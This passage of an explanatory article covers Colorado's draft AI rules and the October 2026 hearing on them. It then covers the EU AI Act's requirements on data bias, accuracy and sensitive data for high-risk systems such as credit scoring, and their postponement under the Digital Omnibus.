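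Colorado's attorney general held a hearing on the new law's draft rules on October 26, 2026. Enforcement was still suspended earlier that month (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology companies, banks and other businesses asked the attorney general to revisit the draft because they thought it might conflict with existing laws and gave them too little time to comply.

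### The European approach

European legislators treat bias in the data as a defect for developers to look for before they sell a system. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must examine the training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. Article 15 requires the same systems to be appropriately accurate and to come with instructions that state their accuracy.

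The AI Act therefore demands both accuracy and attention to bias, and doesn't assume that improving one worsens the other. It doesn't choose between the definitions of fairness or set a permitted gap, as the four-fifths rule does. A developer in the lender's position could examine its data thoroughly, find that the scores were calibrated in both groups, and still not know whether approval rates of 70% and 30% were acceptable.

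Blinding creates a practical problem because developers can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them. Article 10 also allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, as long as they protect the data and delete it afterwards.

These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).
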